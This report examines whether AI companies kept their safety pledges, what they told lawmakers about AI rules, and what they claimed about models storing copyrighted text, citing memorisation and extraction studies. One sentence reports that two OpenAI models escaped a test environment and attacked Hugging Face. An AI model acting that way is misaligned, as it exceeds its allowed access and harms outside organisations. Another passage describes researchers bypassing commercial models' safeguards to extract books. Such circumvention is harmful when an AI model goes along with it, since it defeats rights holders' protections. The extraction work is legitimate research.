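Karnofsky (2026) defended the revision in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He wrote that Anthropic had always been able to change the policy, and that it had specifically warned in earlier versions that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. But he accepted that people had easily got the impression of a binding promise to pause unilaterally, and wrote that "Anthropic is responsible for that".

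A critic replying to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong wrote that Anthropic employees had described the policy as binding "on more than a dozen occasions". The critic had been asking them about a suspected promise not to advance the state of AI capabilities. Employees disputed that this promise existed and pointed to the scaling policy as the explicit commitment to hold the company to. If this account is accurate, the policy's escape clause is a weak defence, because the company's own staff had told people to rely on the policy. The account is one person's recollection of private conversations, though Karnofsky's concession makes it more plausible.

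Zvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments. There is no public evidence that Anthropic reached the point where its old policy required a pause and continued anyway. It publicly withdrew the promise to pause before anyone could test it. The Seoul commitments are more awkward for Anthropic because paragraph IV makes no exception for careless competitors, and Anthropic was still citing those commitments on its website in July 2026. Its best defence is the preamble to the commitments, since it did publish its reasons for the change.

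The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had, like Anthropic, weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally.

In November 2026 Anthropic delayed a model without any stated requirement to do so. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the company moved the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. According to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026), the company wanted time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how well it follows users' intentions and human values. Anthropic was also moving more than 100 additional employees from building models to safety and security work. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), presented the company's measures as voluntary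 and unilateral but maintained that stopping or pausing AI development altogether was "both infeasible and undesirable".

The delay is evidence that Anthropic will sometimes slow down without waiting for its competitors. It is weaker evidence that the company would accept a long and costly pause, because six weeks is short and its shares rose about 7% after the announcement. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Amodei could extend the delay in January. He could also end it, and no outsider has the authority to object.

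### How trackers follow changes

Groups that track commitments need a copy of each one from before the company changed it. METR's *Published company policies* archives nine versions of Anthropic's policy, from 1.0 to 3.4. Anthropic also keeps old versions on its website and provides redlines (copies with the changes marked) for most of the smaller updates. An outside archive is still useful because a company can remove pages from its own site.

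Redlines can reveal changes that are easy to miss. In May 2025 Anthropic amended a footnote about which attackers its stronger security measures had to stop. The footnote had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state, but the new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. Anthropic called the change minor and argued that the model's risks did not depend much on theft by employees. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it placed under those measures. The timing doesn't prove that Anthropic relaxed the standard in order to meet it, but nobody could ask whether it did without the archived footnote.

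Change logs are quicker to read, but companies write them and choose what to emphasise. In Anthropic's log, the entry for version 2.0 explains 11 changes. The entry for version 3.0, which dropped the promise to pause, has only two sentences, which call it a comprehensive rewrite and link to a separate explanation. The new policy's introduction describes the removal plainly, but someone who read only the log would not learn of it. *Silent Revision*, the study of undisclosed changes to safety frameworks, addresses the worse case, in which a company edits the document without logging the change.

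Companies sometimes report their own failures. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days late and that some of its tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. It also extended the interval between tests from three months to six, saying that the shorter interval led to rushed work. A tracker that scored Anthropic only against its current rules would count a test after five months as on time, although it would have been late under the earlier rule.

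Anthropic now also publishes safety goals, and moves them to an archive when it completes or significantly changes them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October 2026 the company met a goal for finding ways around its own safeguards, almost three months early. The goal required its automated system to match or exceed the combined findings of everyone in its bug bounty programme. The archive preserves the original wording and target date, so readers can see that Anthropic didn't lower the standard afterwards, although Anthropic itself judged whether it had met the goal.

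### What each tracker counts as compliance

METR records whether a company has published a safety framework for severe risks, and states that including a document is not an endorsement of its substance. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* says that METR introduced the idea of these frameworks in 2023. Its list is the easiest of the three to check because anyone can open the documents, but it doesn't distinguish a careful framework from a nearly empty one.

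The Midas Project's Seoul Commitment Tracker grades the frameworks against the promises in the Seoul text. It mainly considers what a company has written, but also what the company has done where there is evidence. The group published a harsh report on the results on 19 February 2025. *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025), a press release in Journal of Cyber Policy, stated that most signatories, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had failed to meet every component of the promise. Meta had published a framework and Mistral had not, so the word "failed" covers very different conduct. The grades are also one small organisation's judgement. A second Midas Project tracker, the Watchtower, logs changes to companies' policies without grading them.

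The Future of Life Institute grades companies' overall safety practices, whether or not they signed anything in Seoul. For the July 2026 edition, seven outside experts reviewed nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, including safety frameworks. They used public evidence gathered up to 3 June and companies' answers to a survey. Each expert chose how to weight the indicators and gave a letter grade in each area. The institute averaged the grades and kept the individual ones confidential, so outsiders can't reconstruct a score, unlike with the 30 yes-or-no indicators that Wang and colleagues used for the White House commitments.

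Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic risk and that several panel members share its concerns. Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the index penalises companies that release their model weights and let customers add their own safety controls. That may explain some low marks, but not why Mistral has no safety framework.

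xAI shows how much the choice of test matters:

| Tracker | What it counts | Result for xAI |
|---|---|---|
| METR, December 2025 | A published framework for severe risks | Published |
| Midas Project, February 2025 | Every component of the Seoul promise | Not met |
| Future of Life Institute, July 2026 | Expert grades for safety practices as a whole | F overall, D for safety frameworks |

Part of the difference is timing, since the Midas Project graded xAI's draft. But the final framework did not earn xAI a good grade from the Future of Life Institute either, because the experts considered what the thresholds would require the company to do. They also found no evidence of a meaningful safety team, and gave xAI Fs for its handling of current harms and for governance.

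METR lists Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, among the signatories without a safety framework, and the Future of Life Institute agrees that it has none. The institute still gave Z.ai a D- overall, above xAI's F. On safety frameworks alone, xAI scored higher, with a D to Z.ai's D-. Z.ai avoided an F in that area largely because the institute gave it credit for Chinese regulations, which the company had not written itself. Z.ai also answered the institute's survey, while xAI did not.

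Small differences separate the lower-scoring companies, so their rankings are less informative than their grades. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), xAI scored 1.17 and Z.ai 1.12 on a scale where 1 is a D. By July 2026, xAI had fallen to 0.65 and Z.ai to 0.88. The institute added two indicators on current harms between the two editions, so they did not measure exactly the same things.

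## What companies told lawmakers about AI safety rules

When lawmakers have tried to make AI companies' voluntary promises binding, the companies have told them which rules they would accept. OpenAI's positions are unusually well documented. Between 2023 and 2026 it recommended government licences for advanced models, opposed a California safety bill, asked the White House for relief from state laws, sought a way around a second California bill, and then asked the state to strengthen the resulting law. Some of these changes are reversals, while others are easier to reconcile with its earlier positions.

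### Licensing in Washington, exemptions in Brussels

On 16 May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified under oath to a Senate subcommittee. According to the official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), he suggested "a combination of licensing and testing requirements" for models above a certain level of capability. When Senator Lindsey Graham asked whether companies should need a licence for such tools, Altman replied, "Yes. We've been calling for this." He agreed that an agency should be able to take a licence away, and he called independent audits "very important". Altman could have declined to endorse a new agency, since IBM's witness, Christina Montgomery, told Graham at the same hearing that she didn't think one was needed.

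Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI* reports that the subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, praised Altman's willingness to "commit to specific action". But Altman had not committed OpenAI to anything. Congress would have had to create the agency first, and it did not do so.

OpenAI was more guarded in Europe, where lawmakers already had a draft law, the AI Act. In September 2022 it sent EU officials a paper arguing that its model GPT-3 was not in itself "a high-risk system". The draft put the heaviest duties on high-risk systems, and OpenAI wanted those duties to depend on how customers used a model. Time magazine obtained the paper through a freedom of information request and published it in June 2023. OpenAI replied that officials had asked for its views. Eight days after the Senate hearing, Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI might leave the EU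 if it could not comply with the act. He withdrew the remark within days.

Altman's support for licensing and OpenAI's objection to a definition in the bill are compatible in principle. Altman wanted licences for models more powerful than GPT-3, and a company can reasonably support regulation while objecting to one definition. Still, OpenAI was enthusiastic about licensing when nobody had drafted such a rule, and it tried to narrow a rule that was close to becoming law.

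### The letter against SB 1047

California's SB 1047, introduced by State Senator Scott Wiener in 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to write safety protocols before training, be able to shut a model down, and undergo outside audits. It would also have prohibited the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. OpenAI opposed the bill in a letter, *Senate Bill 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), arguing that rules for frontier models should be "shaped and implemented at the federal level". The company supported the aim of safe development but warned that a "patchwork of state laws" would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California.

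Wiener replied the same day. In a statement reproduced on Longterm Wiki, he said the letter did not criticise a single provision of the bill. He added that leaving California would not help a company, because the bill applied to anyone doing business there, and that it would require large developers to do what they had already promised. Wiener slightly overstated the first point, since OpenAI did object to state agencies enforcing rules on chemical, biological and nuclear risks. That objection has some force because the federal government has most of the relevant expertise.

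Altman's testimony had called for a federal agency, so OpenAI's opposition to California's SB 1047 did not contradict it. The three federal bills that OpenAI endorsed in its letter opposing SB 1047 are harder to reconcile with the testimony. As OpenAI described them, one would have given congressional backing to the US AI Safety Institute, another would have widened access to research resources, and the third would have funded AI education. None would have required developers to test models or obtain licences. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024.

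### The March 2025 comment to the White House

In March 2025, while the Trump administration was collecting comments for its AI Action Plan, OpenAI asked for federal preemption, in which federal policy overrides state law, to spare companies from "overly burdensome state laws". It proposed that companies instead work with the federal government on a "purely voluntary and optional basis". According to *Sam Altman*, a profile by the watchdog group Revolving Door Project, Trump signed an order in December 2025 telling federal agencies to challenge burdensome state AI laws. OpenAI had wanted this, though so had many other companies.

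This was OpenAI's clearest reversal. In 2023 Altman had wanted an agency with the power to put a developer out of business. Now OpenAI was no longer asking for any mandatory safety rules, federal or state, so a preference for federal rules cannot explain the change. OpenAI could fairly say it had reasons to change its policy, since the new administration was hostile to regulation and Chinese competitors were stronger, but the two policies are still inconsistent.

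### How OpenAI responded to SB 53

Wiener's second bill, SB 53, dropped most of SB 1047's requirements and mainly required large developers to publish and follow their safety frameworks. On 11 August 2025 OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, wrote to Newsom about state regulation without naming the bill. In the letter, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, Lehane (2025) proposed that California treat a developer as compliant if it signed "a parallel regulatory framework" such as the EU's code of practice for AI, or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. He also warned against creating an AI version of the California Environmental Quality Act, which businesses often blame for delays.

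OpenAI had announced the week before that it would sign the EU code, and it already had a testing arrangement with the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Under its own proposal, it would probably have satisfied California's law before the law existed. The EU code also implements the AI Act, whose draft OpenAI had tried to narrow in 2022.

OpenAI denies that it opposed SB 53. The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* reports that its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the company had only submitted "comments for harmonization with other standards". Companies have a legitimate interest in avoiding duplicate paperwork, and the bill's September text addressed it by letting the state accept a federal standard that was at least as strict. Lehane's proposal had no such condition, so signing the other framework would have been enough even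 if it required less than California did. Kwon is right that OpenAI never formally registered opposition, but "harmonization" understates a request that could have exempted the company from the law's main duties.

Legislators narrowed SB 53 on 5 September 2025 "to address opposition concerns", according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's September analysis, *SB 53* (2025), which lists the changes. The earlier text appears in the committee's previous *SB 53* analysis (2025), prepared for a July hearing.

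| Provision | Before the September amendments | After |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Annual revenue that makes a developer "large" | $100 million | $500 million |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Loss of control that a developer must report | If it causes death, injury or damage to money or property rights | If it causes death or injury |
| Assessments of catastrophic risk from internal deployment | Published | Confidential summaries sent to the state |

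The committee did not attribute any change to a particular company. The Transformer article *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* reports that the industry made most of its objections in Wiener's office rather than in public.

After Newsom signed SB 53 that month, Lehane wrote on LinkedIn that OpenAI had "worked to improve" it. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, a small non-profit that sponsored the bill, publicly disputed this. He told Goldman (2025), in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law*, that OpenAI had tried to weaken the bill's requirements, and cited the August letter. He also accused the company of using its litigation with Elon Musk to intimidate critics. OpenAI had sent him a subpoena that, by his account, demanded all his private communications about SB 53.

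Kwon answered that Encode had supported Musk in the lawsuit without fully disclosing its funding, and that OpenAI wanted to know whether a competitor was behind it. Encode says Musk does not fund it. OpenAI had a reason to ask about money because Encode had filed a brief backing some of Musk's arguments. Why OpenAI needed messages about a state safety bill is less clear. That does not prove an intent to intimidate, but OpenAI's own head of mission alignment, Joshua Achiam, wrote that "this doesn't seem great".

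### The request to strengthen SB 53

In July 2026 two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. On 21 August OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53. According to the post quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, OpenAI wanted developers to monitor models "under training or evaluation" for conduct that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

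The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* explains that SB 53 had not required OpenAI to disclose the attack. The July 2025 draft might have required it, because that draft covered loss of control that damaged money or property rights, and an intrusion into another company's systems could arguably qualify. Legislators removed those words in September when they made the other amendments. Nobody has shown that OpenAI asked for that deletion, but the industry's objections helped produce a law with the kind of gap that OpenAI later wanted to close.

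OpenAI had good reason to change its position after a serious accident, and it partly acknowledged the change. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open*, called in September for mandatory national safety rules and endorsed four more California bills, including one on standards for AI auditors. He wrote that OpenAI had not endorsed some of these bills before and had reconsidered because of "the recent jump in capabilities". He was less frank about SB 53, which he listed among the laws that OpenAI "has supported". OpenAI did support it by 2026, but only after Newsom had signed it. Calvin called a similar line in the August post "a little funny", though he welcomed the proposal itself.

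The timing also gives reason for suspicion because California's legislature was in the last days of its session, so the request had little chance of becoming law that year. OpenAI was also asking for something it had largely started doing. By September it reported expanded monitoring during training and evaluation, and its framework already required it to slow or stop work that it could not make safe. A legal duty to monitor would have cost OpenAI less than it would have cost a rival that had not yet built such a system.

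*OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports a similar argument from Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared. He said such rules could form a "moat" around established companies by raising costs for newer ones, though he accepted that the protections might also be necessary. The moat argument is weak for SB 53, which applies only to developers that use enormous computing power and places its main duties only on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Most start-ups would be unaffected unless lawmakers widened the law.

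Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, made a more persuasive criticism in September 2025. He complained that the company invoked federal leadership but had never set out coherent principles for federal regulation, and he suspected that its real aim was to "make the number of bills go down". The March 2025 comment supports his reading. OpenAI's 2026 proposals for mandatory testing, independent assessment and incident reporting partly address his criticism. Whether OpenAI backs a federal bill containing these measures will be better evidence of its aim than another statement of principles.

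### Anthropic, Google and Meta on the same bills

Anthropic was more willing to accept state rules, though it also bargained over them. It asked for changes to SB 1047, then told Newsom that the amended bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs" on the same day OpenAI sent its letter of opposition. It endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, within days of the amendments that weakened the bill. In its letter of support, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reproduced, Anthropic wrote that frontier safety was "ideally addressed at the federal level" but that AI progress would not pause until Washington acted. OpenAI also preferred federal rules but drew the opposite conclusion about state ones, so that preference alone does not explain OpenAI's position.

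Anthropic acknowledged that SB 53 would formalise practices it already followed, so supporting the bill required little change from the company. It also argued that, without the law, competition could push developers to cut back their safety programmes. Five months later, it withdrew its own promise to pause, partly because of competition. SB 53 did not prevent this, since it lets a developer change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification.

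Google and Meta each wrote letters opposing SB 1047, but they left public opposition to SB 53 mostly to trade groups. Gizmodo's *California Lawmakers Once Again Challenge Newsom's Tech Ties With AI Bill* notes that Google, Meta and Amazon were members of the Consumer Technology Association and Chamber of Progress, which both opposed SB 53. A trade group's position does not prove what each member wanted, but members can benefit from the group's opposition without having to defend it themselves.

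Political spending adds some evidence about priorities. In August 2025 Meta launched a California super PAC, a committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman backed another super PAC, Leading the Future. Tech Oversight's *Big Tech Buying Influence, Threatening Nonprofits, and … Summoning the Antichrist?* attributes Brockman's support to OpenAI, while Transformer names only Brockman. An executive's donation is weaker evidence of a company's policy than a donation from the company. Tech Oversight is also a campaign group whose California arm supported SB 53.

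Anthropic and OpenAI have both rapidly increased their spending on federal lobbying. Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent $1.6 million in the first quarter of 2026, up from $360,000 a year earlier, and OpenAI spent $1 million, up from $560,000. Meta spent $7.1 million and Google $2.9 million. In the second quarter, Anthropic spent $1.97 million and OpenAI $1.2 million, according to Quartz (2026). These totals cover every subject a company lobbied on, and a large budget like Anthropic's does not necessarily mean that a company opposes safety rules.

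### Enforcement and the public record

It is almost impossible to hold a company to what it tells lawmakers about policy. Altman's support for licensing was an opinion about what the government should do, not a promise to back any licensing bill. He testified under oath, but OpenAI's later opposition to SB 1047 does not show that he lied. The Noerr-Pennington doctrine generally protects the lobbying itself. Consumer law is little help, since few people choose a chatbot because of what its developer tells officials about policy.

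Statements about a company's own conduct are easier to test. Altman also told the senators that, before releasing any new system, OpenAI "engages external experts for detailed reviews and independent audits". Investigators could compare that claim with OpenAI's records.

Without a court, outsiders have to reconstruct a company's position from public documents:

- Hearing transcripts give the exact words and show whether the witness was under oath.
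- Regulatory comments that officials have not published may be available through a freedom of information request, as OpenAI's paper to the EU was.
- Legislative analyses track a bill's changing text and list its supporters and opponents. The September list for SB 53 includes Anthropic but not OpenAI, Google or Meta.
- Letters to governors can fill that gap. OpenAI (2025) published its August letter the day after sending it. A year later, OpenAI's *Senate Bill 1119 (Padilla, Wicks, Bauer-Kahan)* (2026) named a child safety bill in its heading and carried the word "SUPPORT". The 2025 letter had neither a bill number nor a label, which made it easier to deny opposing SB 53.
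- Federal lobbying disclosures, such as OpenAI's *Lobbying Report*, give a company's quarterly spending and the subjects it lobbied on. They need not reveal which side it took, and they do not cover lobbying in Sacramento, for which California has separate filings.

Dates and bill numbers are essential because press reports can confuse one bill with another. Engadget, for example, wrote that OpenAI had opposed SB 53 in 2024, but the bill OpenAI opposed that year was SB 1047.

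Even a complete set of these documents would omit private meetings and some indirect campaigning. Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI* describes a San Francisco Standard investigation into the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition, which campaigned for child safety rules in California. Several people involved in the coalition said they had not known OpenAI was funding it.

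## What companies told courts and the Copyright Office about copying by their models

In 2023, AI companies told the Copyright Office that their models contain no copies of the text used to train them. Researchers can test this claim, and it matters in dozens of copyright lawsuits because a model that contains a book might itself be an unlawful copy of it.

The companies' main defence is fair use, a rule in American law that allows some copying without permission. Judges weigh four factors, including the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the original. They are more likely to accept a transformative use, one that gives the material a new purpose or meaning. A company therefore has a stronger defence if its model learns patterns from books without reproducing their text.

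### The comments to the Copyright Office

In August 2023 the U.S. Copyright Office invited comments on training with copyrighted works, among other subjects, in *Artificial Intelligence and Copyright*. OpenAI answered that "the models do not store copies of the information that they learn from" and that they consist of long strings of numbers. Google wrote that "no copy of the training data" was "present in the model itself". *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) quotes both statements.

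Anthropic (2023) took a similar position with more qualifications. It wrote that a model is made up of parameters, "not the content itself", and that neural networks do not simply memorise documents and stitch them together. But it accepted that a model could memorise parts of its training data "in more limited circumstances". To reduce this, Anthropic removed duplicates from the data and filtered the model's outputs. It said these measures "aim to prevent users from simply prompting Claude to regurgitate training data".

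The Copyright Alliance (2023), which represents rights holders, cited Meta's and Google's comments as examples of relying on the transformative purpose of training. That is a legal argument about fair use, which an experiment cannot settle. The Association of American Publishers' *Reply Comments* (2023) accused some technology companies and their investors of "flawed and inaccurate assertions".

The companies wrote their comments with lawsuits in mind. Music publishers had recently sued Anthropic over song lyrics, and Music Business Worldwide's *Did Anthropic just reveal how it will try to beat Universal’s landmark* treated Anthropic's comment as a possible preview of its defence.

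### OpenAI's "rare bug"

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft on 27 December 2023. *OpenAI defends itself* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2024) reports that the newspaper filed 100 examples of articles that ChatGPT had allegedly reproduced with its complaint. Twelve days later OpenAI (2024) replied in a blog post that such "regurgitation" was "a rare bug that we are working to drive to zero". It said that models memorise text more often when it appears repeatedly in the training data, and that the examples seemed to come from old articles that other websites had copied. It also accused the newspaper of manipulating its prompts, often by including long excerpts from the articles.

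OpenAI went further in court that February, accusing the Times of paying someone to hack ChatGPT and calling the results "highly anomalous", according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says New York Times Used Prompt Hacking for Articles* (2024). A lawyer for the Times had already responded to OpenAI's blog post, telling Fortune (2024) that the company had conceded using the newspaper's work to build ChatGPT. The lawyer's statement was correct but did not address how often ChatGPT reproduced articles.

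In October 2026, OpenAI offered its best evidence on how often ChatGPT reproduces text verbatim. Its expert had examined 20 million conversations and found 24 instances, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). OpenAI said the publishers' own experts had found similarly tiny rates. Its expert's figure is about one conversation in 830,000. Most people would call that rare, but a publisher might not, since a billion conversations at that rate would include about 1,200 reproductions. The figure also measures what ordinary users received, and a model may have memorised much more text than they asked for.

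Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* describes a motion for sanctions in which the Times and other news organisations accuse OpenAI of deleting conversation logs. They also allege that OpenAI hid for two years that it had tools to search its training data and ChatGPT's outputs for their content. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* rejects an earlier accusation that the company destroyed data, but does not discuss the alleged search tools.

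### How researchers measure memorisation

In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models that anyone can download on 200 books. The books came from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 titles that several developers are known to have used for training. They picked half of the 200 at random and chose the rest deliberately, including works by authors who were suing Meta.

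They divided each book into overlapping passages of 100 tokens, which are words or pieces of words, starting a new passage every ten characters. They gave the model the first 50 tokens of a passage and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. This is the product of the probabilities of the individual tokens:

p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

Because the token probabilities are multiplied together, a model that gave every correct token a 90% chance would produce the whole continuation only about 0.5% of the time. Cooper and colleagues counted a continuation as memorised if its probability was at least 0.1%, which requires an average of about 87% per token. They then calculated the share of the book's characters that fell within at least one memorised continuation.

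Lucky guesses could pass a low threshold for memorisation, so the researchers also tested books that the models could not have memorised. They tested Llama models on four books published after the models' training ended. They also tested Phi 4, which was not trained on whole copyrighted books, on titles from Books3. Almost nothing passed except copyright notices and famous quotations, which appear in many other places.

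The results varied widely between books and models. The table shows how much of a book each model had memorised at three stricter thresholds. *Sandman Slim* is by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors who sued Meta.

| Model | Book | At least 1% probability | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
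| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |

Llama 3.1 70B had also memorised almost all of *1984*. The researchers got it to generate the entire text of *Harry Potter* from only the book's opening words, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1. But most models had memorised little of most books, and even Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 0.6% of passages drawn at random from Books3.

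Low averages like this support the claim that memorisation is a rare bug, but copyright protects individual works, and an average can be low even when a model has memorised nearly all of one novel. The finding is harder to dismiss as partisan because Lemley, a Stanford law professor, has represented Meta and the maker of the image generator Stable Diffusion in training lawsuits, according to AI and Copyright's *the rare bug is an existential threat* (2025).

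### Tests on commercial models

Companies that sell access to a model can add safeguards that a downloaded model lacks. In August and September 2025, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues therefore tried to extract 13 books, 11 of them still in copyright, from four commercial models (*Extracting books from production language models*, 2026).

They measured near-verbatim recall, the share of a book's words that the model reproduced in order in long, almost exact runs. A computer program matched the output to the book, joined matches separated by only a few words, and discarded any run of fewer than 100 matching words. This avoids counting common phrases, but it misses passages that the model produced out of order. These are the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*:

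| Model | Near-verbatim recall | Longest run, in words | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 | $1.37 |

The researchers had to bypass safeguards to get Claude and GPT-4.1 to start reproducing the book, but did not have to for Gemini and Grok. GPT-4.1 stopped at the end of the first chapter. Claude also reproduced nearly all of *1984* and two out-of-copyright books. Most other attempts recovered 10% of the book or less.

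The table doesn't rank the models by how much they memorise. Each figure comes from one run, with settings the researchers tuned for that model, and GPT-4.1 produced more text when they tried again chapter by chapter. The sample was also small, and most of the books in it were ones Llama was already known to have memorised.

Ahmed and colleagues notified the four companies in September 2025 and waited 90 days before publishing. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI acknowledged the notice. By late November Anthropic no longer offered Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its app, though the researchers don't attribute this to their findings. When the 90 days ended, the researchers' method still worked on some of the systems.

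In a newer study, Liu and colleagues tested whether AI models would reproduce text from 81 copyrighted books. The standard version of GPT-4o never reproduced more than 26 words in a row, which suggests that its safeguards worked well. Versions of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 customised by the researchers reproduced up to 85–90% of some books. Those percentages combine 100 attempts at each passage and count matches as short as five words, so they overstate how readable the copies were. Still, the customised GPT-4o reproduced 69% of the children's novel *Coraline* in runs of at least 50 words. Liu and colleagues conclude that safety training hides memorised text without removing it.

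### False, outdated or narrowly true

OpenAI's and Google's statements are true in a narrow technical sense, because a model's weights are numbers and nobody could find a sentence of *Harry Potter* by searching through them. But a compressed music file is also a string of numbers, and most people would say it contains the song. If a model can produce a whole novel from a few opening words, the rest of the text must be encoded in its weights. A flat statement that such a model holds no copy is false in the ordinary sense of "copy".

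The companies could fairly argue that the results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro came after their comments, since they released both models in 2025. Nobody has run the same tests on the models they were selling in October 2023. However, Meta had released Llama 1 earlier that year, and its largest version had memorised about a quarter of *Harry Potter* at the 1% threshold. Memorisation was also well known by then. Researchers, including employees of Google and OpenAI, first showed in 2021 that a language model could repeat its training data verbatim. The later experiments mainly showed how much text a model could memorise.

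Google's statement was the least accurate, because it was categorical and Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced most of a novel. OpenAI weakened its own comment only ten weeks later, when it acknowledged memorisation in a blog post. Anthropic's comment was the most accurate. Anthropic admitted that memorisation could happen and promised only to make it difficult for users to obtain the text by simple prompting, and Claude did refuse the researchers' initial requests. Even so, the phrase "more limited circumstances" looks like an understatement, given that a later Claude model had memorised entire novels.

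None of this shows that a company knowingly lied, because it could reply that it was using "copy" in a technical or legal sense, and courts disagree about the word's legal meaning.

### GEMA v. OpenAI and Getty Images v. Stability AI

In November 2025 two European courts considered whether a model can be a copy of its training data. In Munich, GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, had sued OpenAI over nine songs. Klos (2025) reports that both sides accepted that OpenAI had trained on the lyrics, so the hearing centred on whether its models had memorised them. According to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025), GEMA relied on simple user queries, which made it harder for OpenAI to blame manipulated prompts, as it had done in New York.

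The court ruled largely for GEMA. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, it found that GPT-4 and GPT-4o contained the lyrics in reproducible form, and that storing them as probabilities made no difference. Mondaq reports that the judges noted the probabilities of the memorised tokens were often close to 100%. Cooper and colleagues use the same kind of evidence.

OpenAI also invoked an exception in German copyright law that lets companies copy works to analyse them. Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI*, explains that the court applied this exception to the preparation of training data but not to memorisation in the model. The ruling, which OpenAI has appealed, contradicts the company's 2023 statement that its models store no copies. However, famous song lyrics are unusually easy to memorise because they are short and appear all over the internet.

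A week earlier, the High Court in London had reached the opposite conclusion about Stable Diffusion, Stability AI's image generator. Getty Images argued that the model was an infringing copy of its photographs. The judge disagreed because the weights did not store protected works, according to *A landmark decision in Munich*, a comparison of the cases by the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright.

The two rulings conflict less than they seem to, because Getty did not try to prove that the weights contained its pictures. It argued that a model could be an infringing copy simply because its developer had copied pictures to make it. The London court therefore did not have to decide whether a model that has memorised a particular work is an infringing copy. Getty later got permission to appeal.

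### Bartz v. Anthropic and the pirated library

American judges have focused on why a company copied the works and what its users receive. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a case brought by book authors, Judge William Alsup ruled in June 2025 that training Claude on their books was fair use. He assumed for the sake of argument that the models had memorised the books, but the authors had not alleged that Claude gave infringing copies to users. His ruling relied partly on Anthropic's output filters, so the company's statements to the Copyright Office about filtering were relevant to the case.

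Liu and colleagues argue that their findings undermine rulings that rely on such filters. The findings would help future plaintiffs, but they don't show that users are reading novels this way. Users have little reason to, since a pirated copy is free and a run on Claude cost the researchers $120.

Alsup treated Anthropic's collection of books as a separate matter. The company had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies and kept them in a permanent library, even after deciding not to train on some of them. He ruled that later training on the books did not excuse downloading and keeping pirated copies. He did allow Anthropic to buy printed books and scan them. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the claims over the pirated books, about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 titles.

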